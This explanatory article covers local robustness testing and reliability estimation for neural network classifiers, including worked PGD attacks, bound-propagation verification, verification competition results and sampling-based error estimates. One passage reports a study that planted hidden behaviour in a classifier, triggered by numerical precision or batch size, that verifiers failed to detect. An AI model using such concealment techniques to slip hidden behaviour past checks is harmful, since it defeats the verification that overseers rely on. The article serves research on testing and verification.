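# Local robustness testing as evidence for the reliability of classifiers

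## Stability, correctness and reliability

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. Local robustness testing checks whether the classifier keeps its label for a single input when that input changes slightly. Reliability is how rarely the classifier errs on the inputs it receives in use. An engineer who wants to put a classifier into a vehicle or a medical device needs a figure for its reliability, which robustness tests do not supply directly. Since 2020, a group of researchers in Britain has worked on a method for deriving this figure from robustness tests. The method draws on the study of neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most image classifiers, and on software reliability engineering, a field in which engineers were estimating the failure rates of programs long before neural networks were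 widely used.

### Neighbourhoods and adversarial examples

Saying that an input has changed "slightly" requires a measure of distance. A common choice is the L-infinity distance, the largest change in any single coordinate. For example, a greyscale image might have four pixels with brightness values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An altered version with the values 0.28, 0.42, 0.77 and 0.90 is at a distance of 0.08, because the largest change in any pixel is 0.08. A version that differs from the original only in the last pixel, now 0.75, is at a distance of 0.15.

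The neighbourhood of an input is the set of all inputs within a stated radius, written ε. With ε = 0.1, the neighbourhood of the four-pixel image contains the altered version at 0.08 but not the one at 0.15. This neighbourhood is a four-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2. A real photograph has many thousands of pixels, and its neighbourhood is a cube with as many dimensions, far too large to check point by point.

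An adversarial example is an input in the neighbourhood that the classifier labels differently from the input at the centre. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that disturbances from the natural environment, and not just attackers, can produce adversarial examples.

Researchers measure robustness in two ways. Worst-case robustness is a yes-or-no property that holds if the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn point in the neighbourhood the same label as the centre. This probability depends on the sampling distribution, so the definition has to specify one. Many studies treat all points in the neighbourhood as equally likely.

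Suppose that one in a million points in the neighbourhood of one photograph is adversarial, and that half the points in the neighbourhood of another are. Both photographs fail the worst-case test, but their probabilistic robustness is 0.999999 and 0.5 respectively. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, prefer the probabilistic measure because it distinguishes such cases. They add that every practical application tolerates some risk, so the probability of an error need not be exactly zero. The argument weakens when someone is trying to cause errors, since an attacker does not choose points at random. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, accordingly links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety.

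### The probability of an error in use

Both measures describe the classifier around one point. A reliability figure has to cover all the inputs that the classifier will receive in use, weighted by how likely they are. Software engineers call this probability distribution of inputs an operational profile. The same program can have several profiles. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a handbook for suppliers of the European Space Agency, gives the example of operating systems, whose profiles differ dramatically from user to user, so the reliability that each user sees differs dramatically too.

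Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to the input x, y(x) for the correct label, and Op(x) for the probability density of x under the operational profile. The misclassification probability, λ, is then

λ = ∫ 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)] · Op(x) dx

The term 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)] equals 1 where the classifier's label is wrong and 0 where it is right, so the integral over all possible inputs gives the total probability of the inputs it misclassifies. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) call this quantity pmi, for probability of misclassification per input.

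An invented example shows how much the profile matters. A road-sign classifier errs on 0.1% of images taken in dry weather, 1% in rain and 30% in snow. In a town where 90% of images are taken in dry weather, 9% in rain and 1% in snow, λ is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.0030 = 0.0048. In a mountain village where the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, the same classifier has a λ of 0.0626, about thirteen times as high.

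λ descends from an older measure. Some safety systems act only when something calls on them, the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant being the usual example. IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, rates such systems by their probability of failure on demand, or pfd. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, treat each image that reaches a classifier as a demand and each wrong label as a failure. The pfd then equals what machine-learning researchers call the generalisation error, the expected rate of error on new inputs, provided that the new inputs follow the operational profile.

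It makes sense to speak of probability here even though a trained classifier that nobody alters will normally give the same input the same label every time. Strigini and Littlewood argued that failures of software in general are uncertain because nobody knows which inputs cause them or which inputs will come next. Dong and colleagues accordingly read λ as a long-run frequency, the share of errors in an endless series of independently drawn inputs.

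Requiring inputs to be independent is restrictive. Successive frames from a camera on a moving vehicle closely resemble one another, so a classifier that misreads one frame will probably misread the next. Critics of the same model for conventional software have called it "fundamentally flawed". Littlewood and Strigini point out in reply that their 1997 work had already explained how to deal with one of the difficulties, programs that retain memory from one input to the next, by counting a whole sequence of inputs as a single demand. For the camera, a demand could be one approach to a road sign instead of one frame.

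### Stable but wrong, accurate but fragile

Zhao and colleagues separate robustness from reliability with the extreme case of a classifier that labels every input "dog". Because the label never changes, no neighbourhood of any radius contains an adversarial example, so worst-case robustness holds everywhere and probabilistic robustness is 1. But if only one operational input in ten shows a dog, the classifier mislabels the other nine and λ is 0.9. Further robustness tests would not reveal these errors, since they only compare the classifier's labels with one another.

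Reliability requires robustness to the correct label, which these researchers call astuteness. The astuteness of a neighbourhood is the probability that an input drawn from it at random receives the correct label, and unastuteness is one minus that probability. The always-"dog" classifier has an astuteness of 1 around pictures of dogs and 0 around pictures of anything else. If the random draw follows the operational profile, unastuteness is the probability of an error given that the input falls in that neighbourhood, which makes it a local version of λ. Measuring it requires correct labels for altered images that no human has looked at. Researchers usually give these images the label of the original image at the neighbourhood's centre, relying on r-separation, the property that inputs with different correct labels always lie at least 2r apart.

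Even specialists can easily miss this distinction. Zhao defines "total statistical robustness" as the average probabilistic robustness over the inputs a classifier receives in use, and remarks that earlier papers call it reliability. But his formula measures how often the classifier gives nearby inputs the same label as the central input, so the always-"dog" classifier scores a perfect 1. The average measures reliability only if the formula compares the classifier's outputs with the correct label instead, as the 2021 assessment method does.

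A classifier can also be reliable without being locally robust. Suppose it gets 99% of its operational inputs right, but nearly every one of them has an adversarial example within ε. It fails the worst-case test almost everywhere, yet λ is still 0.01, because λ counts only errors on inputs that occur in operation, and the adversarial examples may fill only a billionth of each neighbourhood. If an attacker can find those examples and feed them in, λ no longer gives the failure rate, because the inputs no longer follow the profile used to calculate it. Zhao and colleagues leave attackers out of their work on operational testing because it is hard to describe an attacker's behaviour as a probability distribution over inputs.

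Accuracy and astuteness also differed in a real network, though less sharply. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It misclassified 8.5% of the test images, and its average unastuteness was 23.8% over the 23,000 regions of input space that they estimated to be the most frequent in use. The two percentages are not based on the same images, so the gap is only a rough sign of fragility. In three toy problems, where the inputs were points in a square, unastuteness was instead lower than test error. One classifier had a test error of 1.8% and an average unastuteness of 0.3%. Ordinary accuracy is evidently a poor guide to astuteness, which can be either lower or higher.

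### Testing to find faults and testing to assess

Most work on adversarial examples consists of searching for them, and software engineers have long known the limits of searching for failures. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguish two aims of testing. In debug testing, the tester looks for defects to remove and may choose whatever inputs seem most likely to cause failures. In operational testing, the tester runs the program on inputs with the statistical distribution expected in operation and observes any failures. Only operational testing yields a defensible estimate of reliability, because the number of failures found in debug testing depends on how cleverly the tester chose the inputs, which has no bearing on what users experience.

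Faults also differ enormously in what Strigini and Littlewood call their size, the probability that a random operational input triggers them. They cite a study of field data by Adams, who found that about 30% of the faults in the systems he examined would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred separate faults with a size of one in a billion each lowers the probability of failure by one in ten million. Removing a single fault with a size of one in a thousand lowers it by ten thousand times as much.

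Operational testing is not always the better way to improve a program. Frankl and colleagues compared the two approaches mathematically and found special cases in which each delivers the more reliable software. But the warning also applies to neural networks. Zhao and colleagues argue that a search that ignores the operational profile is likely to waste effort on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or that users will rarely encounter. They propose searching for "operational adversarial examples" in regions where the profile is dense. Their paper is a research plan and reports no experiments, so it does not show how much such a search would help.

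### The proposal to combine robustness with the profile

The 2020 safety framework suggests using robustness results to support a figure for λ. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that lie along a line. A verification tool proves that the classifier's label stays the same within a set distance of each known input. If the proved stretches together cover 95% of the line, and every point on the line is equally likely to come next, λ can be no more than 0.05, the uncovered share. The classifier must also be right at each known input. Otherwise the always-"dog" classifier, whose label never changes, would have a bound of zero. Zhao and colleagues also note that the tool may have bugs and that a neighbour's correct label may differ from that of the known input. An assessor therefore holds the bound with only some degree of confidence, and uses data from operation to raise that confidence.

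In 2021 the group turned the idea into a working method that divides the input space into small cells, estimates the unastuteness of each, and weights the results by the operational profile. Dong and colleagues extended the method to robots and to whole-system safety cases, where the system's safety target determines the maximum λ allowed for the classifier. Zhao wrote in 2025 that a rigorous method for linking robustness evidence to system-level claims was still an open research question.

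A large random sample of correctly labelled operational inputs would estimate λ directly, because λ is defined without reference to neighbourhoods and fragile spots would turn up in the sample as often as they do in use. The known fragility of neural networks is therefore, on its own, a weak reason for Zhao and colleagues to call reliability models without robustness evidence "not convincing".

The better reason is that such samples are scarce. To claim with 95% confidence that λ is below one in 10,000, an assessor needs about 30,000 failure-free tests, each on a fresh input from the operational profile with a known correct label. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a way of enlarging the test set. Each labelled input becomes a seed, and the inputs around it become further test cases that are given the seed's label. This saves human labelling, but the result then depends on whether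 those labels are right and whether the seeds and their surroundings resemble the inputs the classifier will receive.

### From a local result to a claim

A reliability claim based on robustness evidence therefore requires several inferences. The assessor starts with a local result, for instance that the classifier kept its label on 99.9% of the points sampled from a neighbourhood, and then has to show that this label is correct, both at the centre and for the points around it. The assessor also has to estimate how often inputs from each neighbourhood occur in use, because a neighbourhood that supplies one operational input in a hundred affects λ far more than one that supplies one in a billion. The estimate of λ adds up the local error probabilities, each weighted by its neighbourhood's frequency, and must include a figure for the untested parts of the input space.

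λ describes how the classifier will perform in operation, but the assessor has only finite samples, an approximate profile and tools that may be faulty. A complete claim therefore gives both a bound on λ and the assessor's confidence in that bound, for example 95% confidence that λ is at most 0.001. Any doubt about the labels or the profile must be reflected in a looser bound or lower confidence.

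## Searching for and ruling out errors near a test input

Under the strictest standard, a neighbourhood must contain no adversarial examples at all. An attack searches for one, and formal verification tries to prove that none exists. Neither method shows how common adversarial examples are, so assessors use random sampling to estimate that.

A small invented network is enough to follow both methods by hand. It labels two-pixel images "cat" or "dog", and its hidden layer has two neurons:

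h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU, a very common step in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The output layer gives each label a score, and the higher score wins:

cat = h₁

dog = h₂ + 0.5

For the image (0.5, 0.4), h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.1, so "cat" scores 0.9 and "dog" scores 0.6. The network classifies the image as "cat" with a margin of 0.3.

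### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, searches for an input where this margin is below zero. Suppose the radius ε is 0.2, so x₁ may lie between 0.3 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.6. The attack then runs as follows.

1. Start at the centre of the neighbourhood or at a random point in it. Here the start is the centre, (0.5, 0.4).
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how fast the margin changes with each pixel. Near the centre the margin equals 2x₂ − 0.5, so x₁ has no effect, and lowering x₂ by 0.01 lowers the margin by 0.02.
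3. Move each pixel a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the margin. With a step of 0.12, x₂ drops to 0.28 and the margin to 0.06.
4. If a step leaves the neighbourhood, go back to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection. A second step would take x₂ to 0.16, and the projection returns it to 0.2.
5. Check the label. At (0.5, 0.2) "cat" scores 0.7 and "dog" 0.8, so the attack has found an adversarial example. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until the allotted steps run out, and perhaps start again from another random point.

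With ε = 0.1 the same attack fails. The projection stops x₂ at 0.3, where the margin is still 0.1.

If an attack succeeds and the altered image still shows a cat, anyone can confirm the error by running the classifier on that image. A failed attack does not rule out errors, because the search tests only a handful of points and the gradient at each describes only the immediate surroundings. The search may stop at a point where every small change raises the margin, even though the margin is lower elsewhere in the neighbourhood. It may also have no direction to follow, since a ReLU that outputs zero has a gradient of zero.

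This asymmetry also applies to whole test sets. A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and that have no adversarial example in their neighbourhood. Its accuracy under attack is the share that it labels correctly and for which the attack fails. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90, its accuracy under attack is 60%. Its true robust accuracy cannot be higher than that but may be much lower, because a stronger attack might find adversarial examples for some of the remaining 60.

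Stronger attacks have overturned published results in this way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that gave attacks no useful direction. Attacks adapted to those seven broke six completely and one partially.

An annual contest between verification tools provides recent data on how often a plain attack misses an error. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools on the same networks. For each stated property, a tool must either prove it or produce a counterexample, which for a robustness property is an adversarial example. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then briefly attempts a proof. On CIFAR-100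 image classifiers, it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool. On TinyImageNet classifiers, it found 35, while the best tool found 39. On a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it found 38 of 47.

SuperSimple found no counterexamples on SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that PGD has difficulty finding. The overall winner of the competition, α,β-CROWN, found 45. A failed PGD attack is therefore fair evidence of robustness for networks trained in the ordinary way, but very poor evidence for a network built to withstand PGD. Even the favourable figures overstate how well the attack works, because they leave out errors that no tool found.

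### Interval bound propagation by hand

Formal verification works with ranges of values instead of single points, so it can cover a whole neighbourhood at once. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, the verifier computes the lowest and highest value that each quantity in the network could take. For the two-pixel network and the image (0.5, 0.4), the ranges at two radii are:

| Quantity | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
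|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.35 to 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 |
| Score for "cat" | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Score for "dog" | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The sum x₁ + x₂ is lowest when both inputs are at their lowest, and the difference x₁ − x₂ is lowest when x₁ is at its lowest and x₂ is at its highest. ReLU then replaces any negative end of a range with zero.

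At ε = 0.05, the score for "cat" is never below 0.8 and the score for "dog" is never above 0.7. The classifier therefore outputs "cat" at every point in the neighbourhood, including the infinitely many that nobody has tested. At ε = 0.1, the two ranges overlap, so the proof fails.

Yet the network is also robust at ε = 0.1. The lowest score for "cat", 0.7, requires x₁ = 0.4, and the highest score for "dog", 0.8, requires x₁ = 0.6. No image has both values of x₁, but interval bounds treat the two scores as if they could vary independently. The smallest margin for any image in the neighbourhood is 0.1.

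### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if every property it declares proved is true. It is complete if it can also prove every true property. Interval bound propagation is sound but incomplete, as the result at ε = 0.1 illustrates. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that incomplete verifiers usually fail more often as the network gets deeper or the radius larger, because the overestimates build up.

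Better bounds recover some of the lost proofs. Linear bound propagation, which α,β-CROWN uses, encloses each neuron between straight-line functions of the inputs, so that the shared influence of x₁ on both scores largely cancels out. At ε = 0.1 the value of x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and over that range h₂ never exceeds 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075. Putting this limit into the score for "dog" gives

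margin ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. The margin is therefore always positive, so the network is robust at this radius. The bound is still looser than the true minimum of 0.1, and on a deep network a gap like this can again make the proof fail.

Complete verifiers close the remaining gap by dividing the problem into smaller cases, a strategy called branch and bound. In the example, cutting the range of x₁ into four strips of width 0.05 lets plain interval bounds succeed. In the strip from 0.4 to 0.45, "cat" scores at least 0.70 and "dog" at most 0.65, and the other three strips have the same margin of 0.05. Photographs have too many pixels to divide their ranges this way, so verifiers of large image networks usually divide the cases by neuron instead, treating positive and negative inputs to a ReLU separately.

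Only neurons whose input can be either positive or negative need such a split. The two-pixel network has no such neurons at ε = 0.05 and one at ε = 0.1. With n such neurons, there may be 2ⁿ combinations to check, so the time a complete verifier needs can grow exponentially with n. In practice every verifier runs with a time limit, so even a complete one leaves some neighbourhoods undecided.

### Certified accuracy and the bracket around the truth

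Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose neighbourhoods a verifier has proved free of adversarial examples. If the labels didn't have to be correct, a classifier that labels every input "dog" would score 100%, because its output never changes.

If the verifier is sound, certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, but it may be lower because the verifier fails to certify some neighbourhoods that are robust. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are therefore lower and upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Suppose a verifier proves robustness for 45 of the 60 images that survived the attack in the earlier example. True robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, depending on how many of the 15 undecided images are robust.

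One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe allows the same calculation for real networks. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University took six image classifiers that had undergone certified training, which makes networks easier to verify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The last column below adds the undecided share to certified accuracy to give the highest possible true robust accuracy. At a radius of 2/255, each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 steps.

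| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
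| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In the first pair, the wider CNN-7 may be more robust than the standard version, even though its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower, because its range, 60.28% to 74.61%, contains the standard network's entire range. Reports of certified accuracy should therefore include the undecided share.

The table also shows how much accuracy these networks lose. At a radius of 8/255, even ordinary accuracy is below 58%, which is too low for all but a few safety-critical applications. The figures hold only for these test images, and what they imply when the inputs shift is a separate mathematical question.

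### Scale and speed

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had come first among the seven tools that completed the previous year's contest, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The 94% is for a mix of problems, not for image classifiers in general. Almost a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 adjustable parameters and 30 inputs, all of which α,β-CROWN solved. Without these, its rate is 91%. It solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems, on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 63% of a deliberately hard selection of problems on Kaulen's six classifiers. It also proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, but some of these allowed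 only a single pixel to change.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, remain difficult to verify. The competition's transformer benchmark uses a radius of 1/255 and networks of only two or three layers, with accuracies of about 60%. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, and no other tool came close. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example, so a false proof would be hard to expose here. The organisers also penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its extra proofs need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

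Verifiers also have bugs. The organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate. Agate's developer traced part of the problem to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved problems, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. These counts can miss false proofs, because a false proof is usually discovered only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

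Computing time is the other limit. In Kaulen's runs, 2,994 of the 60,000 problems timed out after 1,000 seconds. Those timeouts alone would take a single machine almost 35 days to run one after another. A reliability estimate may need results for thousands of neighbourhoods, and most verifiers solve each one from scratch.

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen reduce the computation needed by verifying several neighbourhoods together. Their tool, BaVerLy, processes each neighbourhood separately up to an intermediate layer and merges a small batch from there on, because images with the same label become more alike as they pass through the network. Merging at the input works poorly because the images are too different. Even the closest pair of test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 0.33 apart in L-infinity distance, far more than a typical radius. If the proof for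 the merged batch succeeds, every neighbourhood in it is robust. If it fails, BaVerLy removes the neighbourhood that seems responsible, analyses it separately and continues with the rest.

On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying neighbourhoods one by one. In the best case it was 4.1 times as fast and cut the total time from 24 hours to 6. This allows more neighbourhoods to be verified in the same time, but it does not remove the exponential growth that makes large networks hard to verify.

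### Variation between training runs

Developers often retrain a network, and two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical networks because random choices, such as the initial weights, depend on a number called the seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested how much the seed matters. They trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, stopping each once it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for every network, allowing five minutes per image.

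The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of neighbourhoods proved robust varied much more. At a radius of 0.007, this share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The gap between the best and worst networks was as large as 83 points. The share varied less among ten networks that identify frost in images of the surface of Mars, with a standard deviation between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the radius.

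Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that claim to improve certified robustness by at most 9.85 points and give no confidence intervals. They conclude that such gains may be due only to the choice of random seed. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas work on certified robustness typically uses special training that may make results more stable. They also chose radii at which the average share proved robust falls from high to low, where slight differences between networks change that share greatly. Finally, they don't separate neighbourhoods that contain real adversarial examples from those where the verifier ran out of time, so some of the variation may come from how easy the networks are to verify.

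To test whether choosing the network with the best score is reliable, Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' scores on each. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so networks that were robust on one half were also robust on the other. For the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311. A weak correlation is to be expected there, because a score near 50% measured on 50 images has a sampling error of about seven percentage points, which is larger than most of the differences between the Mars networks. An assessor who selects a network by its certified accuracy should measure it again on fresh images.

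A certificate applies to only one set of weights. If the developer retrains the network, the old certified accuracy no longer supports a reliability claim, even if ordinary accuracy has not changed.

### Rounding in the deployed network

A proof can also fail to hold for the network as it actually runs, even when the weights stay the same. Verifiers analyze a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while in 64-bit arithmetic it is 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which can vary with the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once.

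Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that these differences can defeat verification altogether. They gave an MNIST classifier hidden behaviour that appears only under certain numerical conditions. One version had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on the same graphics processor throughout, scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

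The researchers then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten detected the behaviour that depended on batch size, but none detected the one that depended on precision. All ten also missed the hardest of the planted behaviours that depended on the order of operations, though it did not appear in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. The verifiers' proofs were correct for the mathematical function but did not cover the program that would run.

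These networks came from an adversary, and rounding would not normally cut accuracy from 98% to near zero. In an untampered network, rounding typically shifts the scores by tiny amounts, which matter only where the margin is also tiny. The competition's organisers encounter such borderline cases, and since 2026 they have rerun every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the network's output there violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives full points but its counterexample does not count against a rival's proof, so two tools can earn full points for opposite answers.

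A reliability claim that rests on certified accuracy therefore also assumes that the deployed program behaves like the network the verifier analysed. Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that removes this assumption, but they point out that bound propagation would be sound for a deployed network if the order of operations never varied and the verifier matched the network's order, precision and rounding exactly. An assessor can get closer to these conditions by fixing the hardware, software and batch size, and repeating the analysis whenever any of them changes. The network's origin also matters, because a supplier who knows the deployment environment could hide behaviour from the verifier. Attacks and operational tests avoid the problem when they run on the deployed system, because any error they find is an error of the program in use.

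## Estimating the probability of error near a test input

Estimating the misclassification probability λ requires an error probability for each neighbourhood, but a yes-or-no result on whether the neighbourhood contains adversarial examples rarely provides one. A proof that there are none means the error probability is zero, provided the label is right. But if an attack finds an adversarial example, the error probability could be anything from practically zero to one. After ordinary training, attacks succeed near almost every test image, so yes-or-no results would leave λ almost unconstrained.

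The two-pixel network shows how much information the worst-case test leaves out, because two neighbourhoods can both fail the test and have very different error probabilities. The network labels the image (0.5, 0.4) "cat", and within the neighbourhoods considered here it switches to "dog" wherever x₂ is below 0.25. At ε = 0.2, x₂ runs from 0.2 to 0.6. If all points are equally likely and all of them show cats, the error probability is 0.05/0.4, or 12.5%. Under the same assumptions, at ε = 0.151, x₂ runs from 0.249 to 0.551 and the error probability is only 0.3%.

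Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed estimating this probability directly. Their measure, written p here, is

p = ∫ 1[f(x) ≠ c] · q(x) dx

where c is the label of the central input and q is the probability density of inputs within the neighbourhood. It equals one minus the probabilistic robustness. It is also the neighbourhood's unastuteness if c is the correct label for every point, which needs separate evidence.

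### Plain Monte Carlo sampling

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw N points independently from q, run the classifier on each, and divide the number of errors by N. The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). For the two-pixel network at ε = 0.2, 10,000 draws would produce about 1,250 errors, and the standard error would be 0.33 percentage points. The formula does not contain the number of pixels or the size of the network, which affect only the amount of computation each run requires.

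When errors are few, an exact method such as the Clopper–Pearson interval is safer than an interval based on the standard error. The upper end of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the value of p at which the observed number of errors or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the value at which that number or more would occur 2.5% of the time. With 5 errors in 10,000 draws, the estimate is 0.0005 and the interval runs from about 0.00016 to 0.0012.

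Zero errors do not mean that p is zero. The chance of drawing N points without an error is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For 10,000 draws the bound is about 0.0003. With fewer draws, an error-free result is weak evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL* that 100 draws will contain no errors 37% of the time even if p is 1%. An assessor needs about three million error-free draws for a single neighbourhood to bring the bound down to one in a million.

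These bounds assume that the assessor fixed N in advance. Someone who keeps sampling and stops when the interval looks good enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues correct for this either by dividing the permitted error among the planned checks or by using a confidence sequence, a set of bounds that hold at all the checks simultaneously. Their procedure accepts if the upper bound is at or below the required threshold, rejects if the lower bound is above the threshold plus a chosen margin, and otherwise returns no verdict.

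The procedure also requires the classifier to give a fixed answer to each input, whatever else is in the batch. Rounding can violate this condition, as it did in the networks whose behaviour depended on batch size. But sampling can measure some of the effects of rounding. Li and colleagues compared networks with versions that a compiler had converted into faster code, drawing random points near a test input and checking whether the two versions agreed. In 840 comparisons with a threshold of one disagreement in a thousand, the procedure accepted 817, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

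### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Plain sampling needs many draws when errors are rare, because the relative error of its estimate is about 1/√(Np) for N draws and an error probability of p. If p is one in a million, a relative error of 10% requires 100 million draws. Webb and colleagues reduced the number of draws needed with adaptive multilevel splitting, which builds on a technique that Kahn and Harris published in 1951.

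The method replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. It uses the margin, the score of the central label minus the highest score of any other label, and treats a margin of zero or less as an error. Few random points have a negative margin, but a tenth of them have a margin below some positive level L₁. Among those points, a tenth have a margin below a lower level L₂, and so on down to zero. The probability of an error is the product of these conditional probabilities:

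p = P(margin ≤ L₁) × P(margin ≤ L₂ | margin ≤ L₁) × … × P(margin ≤ 0 | margin ≤ L of the previous level)

For a uniform distribution and a quantile of 0.1, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw N points at random from the neighbourhood and compute the margin at each.
2. Set the level so that a tenth of the points have margins at or below it. If that level would be negative, use zero instead.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the share of points at or below the level. This share is 0.1 except at the last level, where it may be higher.
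4. If the level is zero, stop. The running estimate is the estimate of p.
5. Otherwise, discard the points above the level and copy the survivors at random until there are N points again.
6. Move each point by M small random steps. If a step would leave the neighbourhood or raise the margin above the level, the point stays where it is for that step. Then return to step 2.

Step 6 is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method for sampling from a distribution that is hard to draw from directly. Without this step, most of the N points would be duplicates.

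If the neighbourhood contains no errors, the level never reaches zero, so the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop it once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report p as zero. This result is a statistical judgement that p is negligible and does not prove that no adversarial example exists.

### The cost of one error in a million

Suppose that p is exactly one in a million. With a quantile of 0.1, the algorithm needs six levels, because 0.1⁶ = 0.000001. If the draws at each level were independent, the squared relative error of the product would be roughly the sum of the squared relative errors of the six factors:

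6 × (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × N) = 54/N

A relative error of 10% requires 54/N = 0.01, so N = 5,400. Six levels of 5,400 points make 32,400 points, about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

Mathematical results support parts of this calculation. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, for a fixed number of levels, the variance is smallest when the conditional probabilities are equal, as they are here. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) shows that, in the limit of many points, choosing the levels during the run gives the same variance as using fixed levels in the best positions. In *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved that the estimate is unbiased if each replacement point is an exact, independent draw from the region below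 the level.

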